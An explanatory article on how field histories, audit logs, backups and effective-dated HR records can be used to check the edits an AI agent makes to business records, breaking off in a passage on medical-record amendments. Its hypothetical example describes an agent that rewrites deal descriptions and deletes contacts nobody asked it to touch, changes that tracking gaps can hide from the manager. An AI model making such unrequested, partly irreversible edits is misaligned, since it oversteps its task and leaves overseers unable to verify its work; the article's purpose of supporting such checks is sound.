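# Field histories in CRM, HR and business record systems as a way to check an AI agent's edits

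## Records, fields and edit histories

A field history is a list of past changes to the values in a business record. Each line gives the field that changed, its old and new values, who changed it and when. The system that stores the record writes the line automatically when it saves the change. Customer databases, ticketing systems, HR databases and electronic health records can all keep such histories. People mostly use them to answer small questions, such as who lowered the amount on a deal last week.

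These histories now have a second use, which is to check the edits that AI agents make. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions in software. Agents now edit business records for people who used to do it by hand. An agent can describe what it did, but the description may be incomplete or wrong, and the field history is often the only independent account of its edits.

### Records and fields

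A record is one stored item in a business system, such as a customer account, a ticket, an employee file or a patient chart. A field is one named value in that record, such as a phone number or a deal's close date, the day the salesperson expects to sign it. Salesforce, which sells software for customer relationship management (CRM, or keeping track of customers and sales), compares its data to database tables. Each table holds one kind of thing, such as the companies a business deals with. Each row is a record, such as the account for IBM, and each column is a field. Vendors use different words for the same things. Salesforce calls a deal an "opportunity", and HubSpot, a rival CRM company, calls a field a "property".

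A field normally holds one value at a time. When someone types a new close date over the old one, the record shows the new date with no sign that it replaced another. Some systems keep a minimal trace of editing in the record itself. In Salesforce, every record has a field for the user who created it and another for the user who last modified it, which Salesforce's *Overview of Data Security* describes as "basic auditing information". The last-modified field doesn't show which field changed or what that field held before, and the next person to edit the record replaces the name in it.

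### What one history entry holds

A field history fills that gap. An administrator chooses the fields to follow, and from then on the system adds a line, called a history entry, whenever the value of one of these tracked fields changes. For each change the system logs the date and time, the user, and the old and new values, according to Salesforce's *Enable Account Field History Tracking*. A constructed entry from the history of one deal looks like this:

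| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Field | Close date |
| Old value | 18 December 2026 |
| New value | 26 February 2027 |
| Editor | Karen Holt |
| Time | 1 December 2026, 10:42 |

The table omits the deal's name because people usually read the entry on the deal's own page. In the database, the entry has to identify its deal. Salesforce's *OpportunityFieldHistory*, a reference page for programmers, lists an ID for the deal alongside the field's name and its old and new values. It defines the old value as the latest one before the change, so the new value in one entry becomes the old value in the field's next entry. As long as no entry is missing, a reader can trace the entries back to find what the field held on any earlier day.

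Each entry covers one field. If Karen Holt changes the close date and the amount and saves once, the system creates two entries with the same time, provided the administrator has chosen to track both fields. None of an entry's five parts gives the reason for the change.

Salesforce's training material gives a typical example. A head of support wants to see which accounts his staff mark each week as having a support plan, so that he can find those whose plan has no expiry date. The administrator turns on tracking for the support plan and expiry date fields and adds the history to the account page as a list. HubSpot's *View a record's property history* describes a side panel that shows the history of one property or of all the record's properties, with a source for each change, such as an import or HubSpot's own AI.

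Even before AI agents arrived, people were not the only editors of records. Salesforce's *Get Started with Field Audit Trail* mentions automated processes that alter records and bulk uploads that modify thousands of fields at once. It describes field history as the "who, what, and when" of a change and recommends it for day-to-day investigations, such as a deal amount that changed yesterday. But the standard feature limits how far back the history goes and which fields it covers.

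### How an agent comes to edit a record

An agent can reach a record through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one piece of software offers to others. Many vendors now package these commands for agents using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Through the MCP servers that Salesforce hosts, an agent running in Claude, ChatGPT or another compatible program can work in a company's Salesforce data on behalf of an authorised user, without the user opening Salesforce. *Connect Claude with Salesforce Hosted MCP Servers* (Ozil, 2026) gives the example of a hotel business whose agent loads upcoming reservations, looks up popular events nearby and writes marketing campaigns around them.

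Salesforce's *SObject All MCP Server* documents tools for searching, reading, creating, updating and deleting records. To update a record, the agent sends the record's ID and a new value for each field it wants to change. The other fields stay the same. To delete a record, it sends only the ID. The deleted record goes to a recycle bin, where a person can recover it for up to 15 days, but the agent has no tool for restoring it. According to the documentation, the agent should confirm with the user before deleting anything.

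The user's permissions limit the agent, so it cannot change a field or delete a record that the user could not. This protects payroll records, for example, from an agent whose user cannot edit them. It protects much less against an agent that misunderstands its task, because a sales manager can edit thousands of records unrelated to any particular request. An administrator can restrict the agent slightly further by choosing a server that allows fewer operations, such as one that can create and update records but not delete them.

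HubSpot offers a similar connection that lets agents create and edit contacts, companies, deals and tickets. Its ChatGPT connector accepts up to 10 records per request, according to HubSpot's *Take Action with ChatGPT*. HubSpot advises people to start with one record and to review the proposed changes before ChatGPT makes them.

If a system has no API, or none that the agent's owner may use, the agent can operate the screen as a person would. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* describes an agent that receives a screenshot and then clicks, types and scrolls. A companion tool for web applications also reads the structure of the page, so the agent can select a specific field instead of a position on the screen. One customer quoted there runs agents inside healthcare and insurance systems that have no API. Microsoft's *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)*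 describes the same approach, with a virtual mouse and keyboard on a Windows computer, and lists data entry and invoice processing among its uses.

However the agent gets access, it changes the same field of the same record, and if the field is tracked, the system adds an entry much as it would for an edit by Karen Holt. The editor named in the entry depends on whose login the agent used.

### Other accounts of the same change

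A field history is easy to confuse with several other things a company may keep, all of which can be relevant to the same edit.

| Account | Who or what writes it | Question a reader can settle with it |
|---|---|---|
| Field history | The system that stores the record | What did this field hold before, and who changed it, when? |
| Audit log | The system, for its administrators and auditors | Who logged in, viewed or did what across the system in a given period? |
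| Version snapshot | The system that stores the record | What did the whole record look like at a given point? |
| Backup | Backup software, usually on a schedule | What did the database hold when the software made the copy, and can we restore it? |
| Agent trace | The agent's own software | What steps did the agent take, and in what order? |

An audit log is the broadest of these. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its glossary entry *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, including accesses and operations. It can therefore include events that change nothing, such as a login or a look at a patient's chart. But it may well show that a user updated a record without giving the value that the update replaced. Companies also tend to have several such logs. Salesforce keeps one of successful and failed logins, going back six months, and another of changes to the system's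 configuration, but neither would show a customer's old phone number.

Product names are a poor guide to what a log is good for, so one has to look at what its entries contain. ServiceNow makes ticketing software for IT departments, and its *Exploring Auditing* uses "auditing" to mean tracking changes to records. The software does this by default for incidents and some other kinds of ticket. Salesforce sells an extended field history under the name Field Audit Trail.

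Unlike a history entry, a version snapshot preserves the whole record, including the fields that did not change, so a reader can see what else was in the record at the time of the edit. Microsoft's *How versioning works in lists and libraries* describes how this works in SharePoint, the company's system for shared documents and lists. With versioning on, each change to a list item creates a new numbered version (1.0, 2.0 and so on). A user can see who made the change and when, view the old version, or restore it.

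The FHIR standard for exchanging health data, published by HL7, defines one request that returns an item as it stood in a particular version and another that returns its history of changes. HL7 recommends that systems support versions, partly to protect the integrity of clinical records, but does not require it. Many systems in daily use do not keep versions, and their owners could not easily rebuild them to do so.

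Backups are for recovering lost data, but they can also help someone find out what changed. In a training scenario from Salesforce's *Investigate Data Changes*, an administrator at a fictional college gets an alert about a mass change to student records and compares backups to find out what changed and whether anyone intended it. Salesforce advertises that users can compare any two backup copies, which it also calls "snapshots", to find data added, deleted or changed in between. Such a comparison shows only the net difference. If an agent changes a phone number at noon and changes it back at three, the nightly copies from before and after will both have the original number, but a field history that tracks phone numbers will have two entries.

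The agent trace is the newest of the five and the only one that the record system has no part in writing. It is a log of the agent's steps and tool calls, which are the model's requests to outside programs, such as "update this record". According to OpenAI's *Tracing*, for each cycle of an agent's work the company's platform stores the model's inputs and responses, the tools it called, the arguments it sent, the results when available, and any work it handed to other agents. Traces get long quickly. In OpenAI's example, one main agent and two helpers produced 11 model responses and 10 tool calls in a 97-second session.

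A trace can hold the user's request, which a field history has no place for, but it can lack the old value of a field, which the history keeps. Salesforce's update tool returns only an indicator of success or error, so the trace of an update will contain the record's ID and the new value. It will contain the old value only if the agent read the record first.

### The running example

In a hypothetical case, a salesperson with 40 open deals is leaving the company. The sales manager asks an agent to move all 40 to a colleague and to postpone the close dates of 25 deals on a list the manager provides, because the new owner will need time to get to know the customers. Each deal in the CRM has an owner field with the name of the salesperson responsible, so the first instruction means changing that field on all 40 deals.

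The agent does both, and also does some tidying that nobody asked for. On three of the deals, it rewrites the description, a long text field where the departing salesperson had kept notes on the customer. It also deletes two contacts, the records of individual people at customer companies, because it takes them for duplicates.

| Change | Number | Did the manager ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| New owner on a deal | 40 | Yes |
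| Later close date on a deal | 25 | Yes |
| Rewritten description on a deal | 3 | No |
| Deleted contact | 2 | No |
| **Total** | **70** | 65 yes, 5 no |

The last five are unrequested changes, which the task did not call for. They may be harmless. A rewritten description may be easier to read, and the two contacts may have been duplicates. But a rewrite can also drop the only sentence about a discount that the salesperson promised by phone, and two contacts with the same surname at the same family firm can be a father and son. The 65 requested changes may also contain errors. For example, the agent could have postponed the right number of deals, 25, but included one that was not on the list.

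The 70 changes are spread over 42 records (40 deals and two contacts). An agent using Salesforce's tools could make them in as few as 42 calls, since one call can update several fields of the same record. The manager did not see the changes being made, and the deals in the CRM now look roughly as expected. Can the manager find out from the records' histories what the agent did, and whether it was right?

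## How CRM and ticketing products record a field change

The sales manager in the running example can see only the changes that the CRM has recorded, and products differ in what they record. HubSpot keeps a history of every field from the start. In Salesforce, an administrator has to turn on tracking first, and edits made before then leave no entry.

### One edit in Salesforce

Salesforce calls a table of one kind of record an "object", so all of a company's deals belong to the opportunity object. To turn on tracking, an administrator opens the field history page in the setup menu, picks the object, enables its history and ticks individual fields, up to a fixed number. According to Salesforce's security guide, the system tracks old and new values for most fields. For large text fields, and for fields where a user can pick several values at once, it tracks "changes only", so the entry shows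 who edited the field and when, but neither of the values. A deal's description is a large text field, so even if it were tracked, the manager could learn that someone edited three descriptions but would not find the departing salesperson's notes in the history.

Salesforce tracks only changes made after the administrator saves these settings, so turning tracking on after an agent has finished its work does not help check that work.

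The administrator also has to add the history to the record page, as in the support-plan example from Salesforce, and this step is easy to forget. If nobody does it, the system still writes the entries, but most users will never see them.

Suppose that Karen Holt now opens a deal, types 26 February 2027 over 18 December 2026 and saves. Salesforce updates the deal and also adds a row to a separate table, which holds the history of that object. For accounts this table has the name AccountHistory, according to Salesforce's *Field Audit Trail*. For deals it is OpportunityFieldHistory. The new row might look like this (the values are constructed):

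| Column | Content |
|---|---|
| OpportunityId | 006Kd00000B7xQz |
| Field | CloseDate |
| OldValue | 2026-12-18 |
| NewValue | 2027-02-26 |
| CreatedById | 005Kd00000A2mLp |
| CreatedDate | 2026-12-01T10:42:07Z |

The two long codes identify the deal and Karen Holt. On the deal's page, Salesforce shows her name instead of the code and writes dates in each user's local format. A change to 5 August 2012 appears as 8/5/2012 to an American user and as 5/8/2012 to a British one, which could confuse two colleagues comparing screenshots.

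All deals share one history table, so a person with the right permissions can collect entries from many deals at once. This query asks for every change of close date on 1 December:

```
SELECT OpportunityId, OldValue, NewValue, CreatedById, CreatedDate
FROM OpportunityFieldHistory
WHERE Field = 'CloseDate'
  AND CreatedDate >= 2026-12-01T00:00:00Z
  AND CreatedDate < 2026-12-02T00:00:00Z
```

If the agent did its work that day and nobody else postponed a deal, the query returns 25 rows. The same query for the owner field would return 80 rows for 40 reassigned deals, because when a field that points to another record changes, Salesforce writes two rows, one with names and one with IDs.

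According to Salesforce's reference page for these tables, *StandardObjectName History*, a query can filter by the name of the field but not by its old or new value. To find every deal that somebody moved to 26 February, one has to fetch all the close-date changes and filter them afterwards, for example in a spreadsheet. The times are precise only to the second, and Salesforce doesn't guarantee the right order for two updates to the same field within one second. Two people will rarely make updates that close together, but a program might if it corrects its own mistake immediately.

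A query of the contact history will also not return the two contacts that the agent deleted, because Salesforce deletes a record's history along with the record. The only exception is any copy kept in the archive that Salesforce sells as an add-on.

### How five other products compare

The comparison below includes HubSpot, ServiceNow, Jira (an Atlassian ticketing product that software teams use heavily), Zendesk (which handles customer support requests) and Dynamics 365 (Microsoft's rival to Salesforce).

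| Product | On by default? | One entry covers | Where an ordinary user sees it | Searchable across records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | No, an administrator picks objects and fields | One field | A list on the record page, once an administrator adds it | Yes, by query |
| HubSpot | Yes, for all fields | One field | A side panel on the record | Only by exporting one field's history at a time |
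| Jira | Yes | One save, with a line for each field | History, in the ticket's Activity section | Six fields only |
| ServiceNow | For incidents and some other kinds of record | One field | History, in the record's menu | Yes, in the audit table, but slowly |
| Zendesk | Yes | One update, with an event for each field | In the ticket, after clicking an icon | By a program that reads all the updates |
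| Dynamics 365 | No, an administrator enables it for the system, the table and the field | One save, with the fields it changed | Audit History on the record, if the user's role allows it | Administrators can filter a summary |

HubSpot automatically tracks the history of all properties, including those a customer has added, according to a reply in *API to fetch property history*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Once auditing is on for a ServiceNow table, the software tracks every field unless an administrator lists fields to exclude or lists the only ones to include. The setting doesn't carry over to related tables, so turning on auditing for the general table of IT equipment doesn't turn it on for the separate table of computers.

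Whether an edit is recorded can depend as much on how it arrives as on the settings. ServiceNow does not audit changes that come in through import sets, its tool for loading data in bulk. HubSpot does record imported changes, and it lists "Import" among more than 50 possible sources of a change. An agent that loads a spreadsheet of 500 corrections could therefore leave 500 entries in HubSpot and none in ServiceNow.

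#### Entries for fields and entries for saves

Jira keeps its change history in two linked tables. Atlassian's *Database*, written for the version that companies run on their own servers, shows what happens when a user closes a ticket. One table gets a row with the ticket, the user and the time, and the other gets a row for each changed field. In this example, the status went from "Open" to "Closed", and the resolution went from empty to "Fixed". Both rows point back to the same row in the first table, which identifies them as part of the same save.

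Zendesk has a similar arrangement, in which each update of a ticket is an "audit" and the individual changes are "events". An example in Zendesk's *Ticket Audits* shows one update that changed a ticket's status from "new" to "open" and sent a notification, along with the IP address the update came from. The record of the notification is useful to anyone checking an agent, because an email to a customer can't be undone the way a field change can. Zendesk leaves these events out of the normal view of a ticket, so a user has to click an icon to see them among the comments.

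Salesforce, HubSpot and ServiceNow record each field change as a separate entry. To see which changes somebody made together, a reader has to look for entries with the same user and time. This works well enough when a person types into forms, but less well when a program saves several times in a second.

The products also differ in how they show the old and new values. HubSpot's side panel has columns for the new value, the date and the source, but none for the old value, which the reader has to find in the next older line. Jira stores both a code and a name for values such as a status, so the history stays readable if the company later deletes that status. ServiceNow's audit table stores only a code when the field points to another record, according to ServiceNow's *Viewing Sys Audit and Audit Relationship Change tables*. When a ticket passes from one technician to another, the raw table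 shows two long codes and no names.

ServiceNow intends to keep audit rows forever, so the raw table grows until searching it becomes slow. Users normally read a temporary "history set" instead, which the software creates by copying the relevant rows when someone opens a record's history. ServiceNow's *Differences Between Audit and History Sets* notes that the system can regenerate a history set after it expires, so the history can still be viewed later. ServiceNow's *Knowing about History sets* warns against using history sets for reports. They exist only for records that someone has recently created or viewed, so a report based on them would miss a ticket that an agent changed and nobody has opened since.

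Until recently, ServiceNow could also lose history entries. It wrote them in the background after saving the record, so a change could go unrecorded if something cancelled the operation in between. In the Brazil release, whose documentation dates from September 2026, ServiceNow writes the entry in the same operation as the change. Customers who explicitly set the old behaviour have to remove that setting before the new behaviour applies.

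#### Searching more than one record

All six products let a user with the right permissions see the history of one record. Collecting the changes made to many records in one place is harder.

In HubSpot, users have to export the history of each property separately. HubSpot's *Export property history* describes a file that lists every record that has, or once had, a value for that property, with the values ordered from newest to oldest. The file includes the source of each change only if the user ticks a box for it. The manager in the running example would need separate exports for the owner, the close date and the description, and might not think to request the last one. Exporting also requires permission to edit all records of that kind, which many managers won't have.

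Jira can search its history directly, but only for six fields: assignee, fix version, priority, reporter, resolution and status. A search such as this one finds the tickets that Karen Holt handed to somebody else on 1 December:

```
assignee CHANGED BY kholt ON "2026/12/01"
```

According to Atlassian's *JQL operators*, a search can also specify the old and new values, which Salesforce queries cannot. The search returns a list of tickets, so a person still has to open each one to read the entries. The six fields it covers do not include due dates or descriptions. For a field that a company has added itself, Atlassian's *How to identify and list when a field value was changed* suggests buying an add-on or querying the database.

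Zendesk lets a program page through the updates of all tickets. A developer could reasonably do this, but a support manager is unlikely to. In Dynamics 365, administrators can filter the summary of audit entries by user, date and kind of record, then open an entry to see the values.

### Tracking chosen fields or all of them

There are good reasons to track only some fields. Each entry takes time to write, and ServiceNow warns that auditing very busy tables can slow the system down. A complete history can also be tedious to read. ServiceNow describes a record with 132 updates, of which the system audited only seven. It says it leaves out updates from its inactivity monitor because one incident could have hundreds of them. In HubSpot, one property stores the last page a contact visited on the company's website, and the history records every change to it as the contact browses. Readers therefore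 need the history panel's filters for property, source and date.

But an administrator who chooses fields in advance has to guess which changes somebody will want to look up. The guess is fairly easy for edits by people, because salespeople change amounts, stages and close dates, and managers argue about those fields. An agent's unrequested changes are harder to foresee. Suppose the administrator in the running example had sensibly chosen to track the owner and the close date. In Salesforce, the histories would then show all 65 requested changes but none of the five unrequested ones, because the three rewritten descriptions would be in an untracked field and the histories of the two deleted contacts would be gone. A manager could check every entry, find them all correct and conclude that the agent had done exactly what it was told.

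This also makes an empty history hard to interpret. If a deal's history has no entry for the description, either nobody changed the description or the system wasn't tracking that field. The history looks the same in both cases, so the reader has to check the administrator's settings, including the date tracking began.

### Storing differences or whole versions

All six products store differences, meaning only the values that changed, whereas SharePoint saves a new version of the whole list item each time.

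Storing differences makes it easy to see what changed. Suppose each deal has 60 fields and the agent saves each of the 40 deals once, changing 68 values in total: 40 owners, 25 close dates and three descriptions. A system that stores versions would keep 40 new copies containing 2,400 values, 2,332 of them unchanged. A person can't find the 68 changed values by reading the copies, so software has to compare each copy with the one before it.

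Versions are better than differences for finding out what a record looked like at an earlier time. With differences, a reader has to trace each field back through its entries, which for a whole deal means doing so 60 times. If a field has no entry after 30 November, the reader has to assume that it already held today's value then. That assumption holds only for fields that the system tracked throughout. If an agent changed an untracked field this morning, the reconstructed record would show the new value for 30 November, with no sign of the error. A stored version from 30 November would contain the correct value whether or not the field was tracked.

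Edits to long texts are hard to check in both Salesforce and Jira. Jira keeps the text of a description from before and after an edit, which is more than Salesforce does, but it doesn't mark the differences, as a reply to arndt_haas (2025) on Atlassian's user forum points out. If an agent drops one sentence from a 300-word description and rewords the rest, the reader has to compare the two texts to find the omission.

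### Edits that set off other edits

Many companies set up rules that run whenever someone saves a record. A rule might mark a ticket as urgent if the customer has an expensive contract, or fill in a sales region from a postal code. Zendesk calls these rules triggers and checks all of them in order each time someone creates or updates a ticket. One trigger's action can affect another. A single edit can therefore produce several more that the editor didn't make and may not know about.

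Suppose the company in the running example has a rule that sets a review date two weeks before each deal's close date. After Karen Holt's edit, the list on the deal's page would look roughly like this:

| Time | User | Field | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:42:07 | Karen Holt | Close date | 18 December 2026 | 26 February 2027 |
| 10:42:07 | Karen Holt | Review date | 4 December 2026 | 12 February 2027 |

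Salesforce normally records an edit made by an automation rule under the name of the user whose save triggered it, even if that user never touched the field. Nothing in the entry distinguishes the rule's edit from the user's own. Suppose an agent postpones 25 deals and a rule changes the review date on each one. The manager didn't ask for those 25 date changes, so they look like unrequested edits by the agent. The manager can find out whether a rule made them by asking whoever maintains the rules.

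A rule can even put a value into the history that the record never held. In Salesforce's example, a user creates a record with the postal code 12345, and a rule changes it to 94619 before the system stores anything. The history still has two entries, one from blank to 12345 and one from 12345 to 94619.

Other products label these edits more clearly. In HubSpot, the source column shows "Workflow" for a change made by one of the company's automatic rules and "HubSpot Calculation" for a value the software calculated from other data. For a change a person makes on the screen, it shows "CRM UI" with the person's name and email address. Octane, a Micro Focus product for managing software development, adds the words "(Changed by Rule)", according to Micro Focus' *History and auditing*. ServiceNow runs some automated processes under a system or guest user, so the reader can tell that no person made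 the change but not which process did.

Zendesk keeps more detail, though partly in places that only programs read. Its ticket events show whether a trigger has fired. If an event's origin differs from that of the update it belongs to, the event records its origin separately, according to Zendesk's *Ticket Audit events reference*. For record types that customers define, events include the ID of the trigger responsible, so one can look up the rule, according to *Custom Object Record Events*. When Zendesk notifies other software about changes to a ticket, all the changes that follow from one action have the same sequence ID, according to *Ticket events*. A program could use that ID to group the agent's own edit with its consequences, but might not be able to separate them, because Zendesk doesn't promise that the order within the sequence is right.

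Some edits made by rules don't appear in a record's history. For most objects, Salesforce tracks a rule's change only if the user who triggered the rule has permission to edit what it changed. Otherwise the rule still changes the record, but Salesforce writes no history entry. For example, a careful administrator might give an agent a login that can edit close dates and very little else. If the agent postpones a deal and a rule then changes the review date, which that login can't edit, the deal will have a new review date but no history entry to explain it. Salesforce would have written the entry if the agent had used the login of a manager with wide permissions.

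## Effective dates and entry dates in HR systems

In CRM and ticketing products, a field has one current value, and any earlier values are in its history. HR systems often keep several values of a field in the record itself, each with the period in which it applies. The salary in an employee file might look like this:

| Monthly salary | From | Until |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 1 March 2026 | 30 June 2026 |
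| $4,300 | 1 July 2026 | No end date |

HR systems store each salary with the date it takes effect, because a change in pay rarely starts on the day somebody enters it. HR staff can enter next January's raise today, and payroll can look up the salary for any month. The resulting list resembles a field history, with an old value, a new value and a date, but the date is when the new salary took effect. A row for a raise dated 1 July doesn't show who entered the raise, when they entered it, or whether the row previously held a different figure.

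### Two dates for every value

A value's effective date is the date it starts to apply, and its entry date is the date it went into the system. Workday, a large maker of HR software, always records the entry date without asking users for it, according to its *Concept* page on the two dates. In the page's example, a recruiter uses the system on 1 March to enter new employees who start work on 1 April. A list of employees as of 15 March leaves them out, although their details were already in the system.

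Database researchers worked out this distinction in the 1980s, using the terms "valid time" and "transaction time". *Proposed Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Clifford and colleagues, 1993) defines a fact's valid time as the time when the fact is true in the reality the database models, and its transaction time as the time when the database stored it. A valid time can lie in the future, and people can revise it when they find a mistake, but a transaction time can't be later than the present and nobody can change it afterwards.

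Snodgrass and Ahn (1985), in *A Taxonomy of Time in Databases*, sorted databases by which of the two times they keep. Their example is Merrie, a university teacher who became a full professor on 1 December 1982. Nobody entered the promotion until 15 December. Suppose someone later asks what her rank was on 5 December:

| Dates the database keeps | Snodgrass and Ahn's name | Answer for 5 December |
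|---|---|---|
| Neither | Static | None, only her present rank |
| Entry dates only | Static rollback | Associate professor |
| Effective dates only | Historical | Full professor |
| Both | Temporal | Either, depending on the question |

"Full professor" is the correct answer, but a database that keeps only effective dates can't show that it had the wrong rank for two weeks. Snodgrass and Ahn point out that such a database keeps no record of corrected errors. The salary table above has the same limitation.

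*Temporal Patterns* (Fowler, 2005) applies the idea to payroll. A company pays an employee $100 a day and runs its payroll on 25 February. On 15 March it learns that the rate had been $211 since 15 February. The rate for 25 February is now $211, but only the old figure of $100 explains the cheque the employee cashed. The company makes up the difference on 26 March, then learns on 4 April that the correct rate was $255. The current rate history goes straight from $100 to $255 and omits the $211 rate, though the company has paid wages at that rate.

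Systems that keep both an effective date and an entry date are called "bitemporal", and they can be complicated to build. Fowler suggests a simpler way to get most of the benefit by keeping an ordinary log of changes with both dates on each entry.

### A raise entered in October

Suppose Maria Lopez has earned $4,000 a month since 1 March, and her employer pays salaries at the end of each month. On 14 October, an HR manager asks an agent to raise her salary to $4,300, effective 1 July. The agent inserts a row starting on 1 July, and the system ends the earlier row on 30 June. The salary table at the start of this section shows the result.

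A log with both dates might have this entry (constructed) for the agent's edit:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Field | Monthly salary |
| Action | New row |
| New value | $4,300 |
| Effective date | 1 July 2026 |
| Editor | HR agent |
| Entry time | 14 October 2026, 09:15 |

Payroll has already paid Maria $4,000 for each of July, August and September, so it owes her another $300 for each month, or $900 in total before tax. It also has to redo anything it calculated from her salary in those months, such as overtime or pension contributions. October's salary hasn't been paid yet, so it needs no correction.

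The dated series is accurate, but it doesn't show that anything needs recomputing. Someone comparing it with Maria's July payslip might think payroll ignored a raise that was already in the system. The entry date shows that payroll used the right figure at the time.

### When the agent corrects the July row

Now suppose Maria already had a raise in July. In June, somebody entered $4,200, effective 1 July, and payroll paid her that amount for three months. In October, the manager notices that the amount in her contract is $4,300 and asks the agent to fix it. The agent opens the July row and overwrites $4,200 with $4,300.

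The dated series is again the same two rows, and the $4,200 is gone. At least three different sequences of events could have produced it:

| What happened | Paid for July to September | Still owed |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody entered $4,300 in June | $12,900 | $0 |
| The agent inserted $4,300 in October | $12,000 | $900 |
| Somebody entered $4,200 in June and the agent corrected it to $4,300 in October | $12,600 | $300 |

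A checker who sees only the series can't tell which of these happened, or whether the agent edited the row at all.

An agent can also choose the wrong kind of edit. If the manager had wanted the $4,300 to start in October, the agent should have inserted an October row instead of correcting the July one. The correction would have left the series looking just as tidy, but it would have given Maria the higher salary three months early, and payroll might pay her $300 that nobody had approved.

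### Insertion and correction in named products

Oracle's HR software, Oracle HCM Cloud, has an "Update" action that inserts a dated row and a "Correct" action that overwrites an existing one. In Oracle's *Examples of Correcting Date-Effective Objects*, a user enters a wrong phone number for an office on 11 December and corrects it ten days later. The row then holds the right number with a start date of 11 December. Oracle comments, "Because you corrected the object, no change history exists."

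All the rows in a series have the same creator and creation date, according to Oracle's *Date Effectivity*, so these details can't identify who added a later row. Most kinds of data allow only one row per day. If an agent updates an office phone number three times in a day, the series keeps only the last number, as Oracle's *How You Make Multiple Updates to Date-Effective Objects in One Day* explains. Job assignments, however, can have several numbered rows for the same day.

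PeopleSoft, an older HR product that Oracle also sells, restricts who can make corrections. According to Oracle's *Using Effective Dates*, users can normally add a row dated no earlier than the current one, but only those with "Correct History" access can change current or past rows. In Maria's case, an agent without this access could still insert the July raise in October, because her current row would date from March, but it couldn't overwrite an existing July row. Withholding the access would therefore prevent the edit that is hardest to check, though some work requires it. SDCOE's *Correct History for PeopleSoft*, a training page from San Diego County's education office, lists changes to past pay rates among the uses of this access and explains how to make them without overwriting old data.

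In SAP SuccessFactors, users open a field's dated values through the "History" screen, where they can choose "Insert New Record" or "Edit". After a user edits a wrong ZIP code, the row shows only the corrected code, according to SAP's *Modifying an Effective-Dated Record When Changes are Needed in Employee Central*. Changes made from this screen also don't trigger the approval process that SAP can require for ordinary changes, so a correction can replace a value without a second person seeing it.

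In all these products, a reader who wants an overwritten value needs a source other than the dated series. Three of the makers document audit reports for this purpose:

| Product | Where to look for an overwritten value | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle HCM Cloud | Audit reports, if an administrator turned on auditing for the field | Users with the View Audit History privilege, such as internal auditors |
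| SAP SuccessFactors Employee Central | Change audit reports | Users with the Generate Change Audit Reports permission |
| Workday | Audit reports | Members of the Auditor security group |

Auditing in Oracle HCM Cloud is off by default. An administrator chooses which kinds of data and which fields to audit, much as in Salesforce. Salary is one of the choices, and an Oracle blog post lists corrections among the changes that auditing covers. Workday, by contrast, records the old value, new value, person and time for every change a user makes, according to its *Concept* page on auditing. An auditor can therefore trace a value back to its first entry.

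### Running an audit report

SAP's reports come close to the log that Fowler recommends. Each line shows the old and new values, the editor, the time of the change and the effective start date. A letter shows whether the editor inserted (I), updated (U) or deleted (D) a row. For Maria's raise, an I would indicate a new July row, while a U would indicate a correction, with $4,200 as the old value. According to SAP's *Creating Change Audit Reports* (2026), the logs include changes made on screen, through an API or by importing a file. This logging is always on in Employee Central, the part of SuccessFactors that stores employee files.

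The reports are less convenient than a history panel in a CRM. Data from one day becomes available only after 8 am UTC the next day, so a manager can't check an agent's work as soon as the agent finishes. A report covers at most 31 days, and SAP deletes the finished file after 48 hours. Only the person who created the report can download it.

A personal data report can cover either changes to particular employees' data or changes that one user made to other people's data. The report by user is better for checking an agent that has its own login, because it can also show edits to employees the manager never mentioned. A report on Maria alone would not show a raise that the agent gave to another Maria Lopez by mistake.

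Access to these reports is often a bigger obstacle than their format. The HR manager who asked for the raise knows it should start in July, but may not have permission to see the value the agent replaced. An auditor can see the old value but wouldn't know whether July was right. They need to check the edit together, or the manager needs access to a report that shows the old value.

### Edits through an API

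On a screen, a person can see whether a button updates or corrects a record. An agent using an API has to make the same choice in its request. In Oracle's API, the agent does this with one word in the request's header, which holds instructions for handling the data. Oracle's *Manage Date Effective Objects* lists UPDATE and CORRECTION among the options.

Suppose an employee has worked in department D1 since 1 January 2016, and a program changes the department to L1 on 25 February 2019. With UPDATE, the D1 row ends on 24 February and an L1 row begins the next day, as in Oracle's *Date Effective Update*. With CORRECTION, L1 overwrites D1 in the existing row, so the employee appears to have worked in L1 since 2016.

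SAP's API has an "upsert" command, which updates a row if it exists and otherwise creates one. Its "full" form deletes existing data before creating the new row. Neither form applies the role-based permissions that limit what users can do on the screen, according to SAP's *Configuring Write Operations in EC OData*. So a company can't rely on those permissions to stop an agent from editing salaries this way.

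According to an SAP support note, when an upsert to a one-off payment such as a bonus omits the sequence number, it deletes the old row and creates another with a new creator and creation date. An agent's small correction to a bonus can therefore look like a new bonus that the agent entered.

HiBob, another HR software company, used to accept updates to an employee's work history without an effective date and fill in the current date. According to HiBob's *Employee data API*, this could add an unexpected row instead of changing the intended one, and leave misleading audit logs. HiBob now requires the date and advises developers to have their programs read the existing row first and write it back with the same date. Usefully, an agent that does this also records the old value in its trace.

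### Checking the raise

A reviewer checking Maria's raise should start with the audit report for the agent's login and then open her file. If the effective date is earlier than the entry date, the reviewer needs to find every payday in between. If the agent inserted a row, the reviewer should check that the previous one ends on the right day. If the agent changed a row, the reviewer should compare the old value with the payslips and make sure the manager asked for a correction. A deletion followed by a new row with the same effective date may also be a correction.

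If no audit log covers the salary field, the payslips from July to September are probably the best remaining evidence. Payslips for $4,200 would show that payroll used a figure no longer in the series, and that it now owes Maria $300. They wouldn't show who replaced the figure or when.

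## Amendments to medical records

Clinicians usually correct a medical chart by amendment, which means adding the correction while keeping the original content available. By contrast, an agent that corrects a salary in an HR system can wipe out the old figure. A chart should keep the original because someone may already have acted on it. Suppose a clerk enters a child's weight as 32 kg instead of 23 kg, and a nurse gives the dose for a 32 kg child. If the clerk then overwrites the weight, the nurse will appear to have miscalculated the dose.

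US rules for amending medical records depend on whether a patient asked for the change, whether Medicare is reviewing the chart, and what software the hospital uses.

### When a patient asks for a correction

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main US law on the privacy of health information. Section 164.526 of its regulations lets patients ask a clinic, hospital or insurer to amend information about them. Suppose Ellen Novak reads in her chart that she smokes a pack a day. She stopped in 2019, so she asks her clinic to correct it. The clinic has 60 days to act, or up to 90 with an extension, according to *Requests for Amending Medical Records*, a guide for doctors from the liability insurer MICA.

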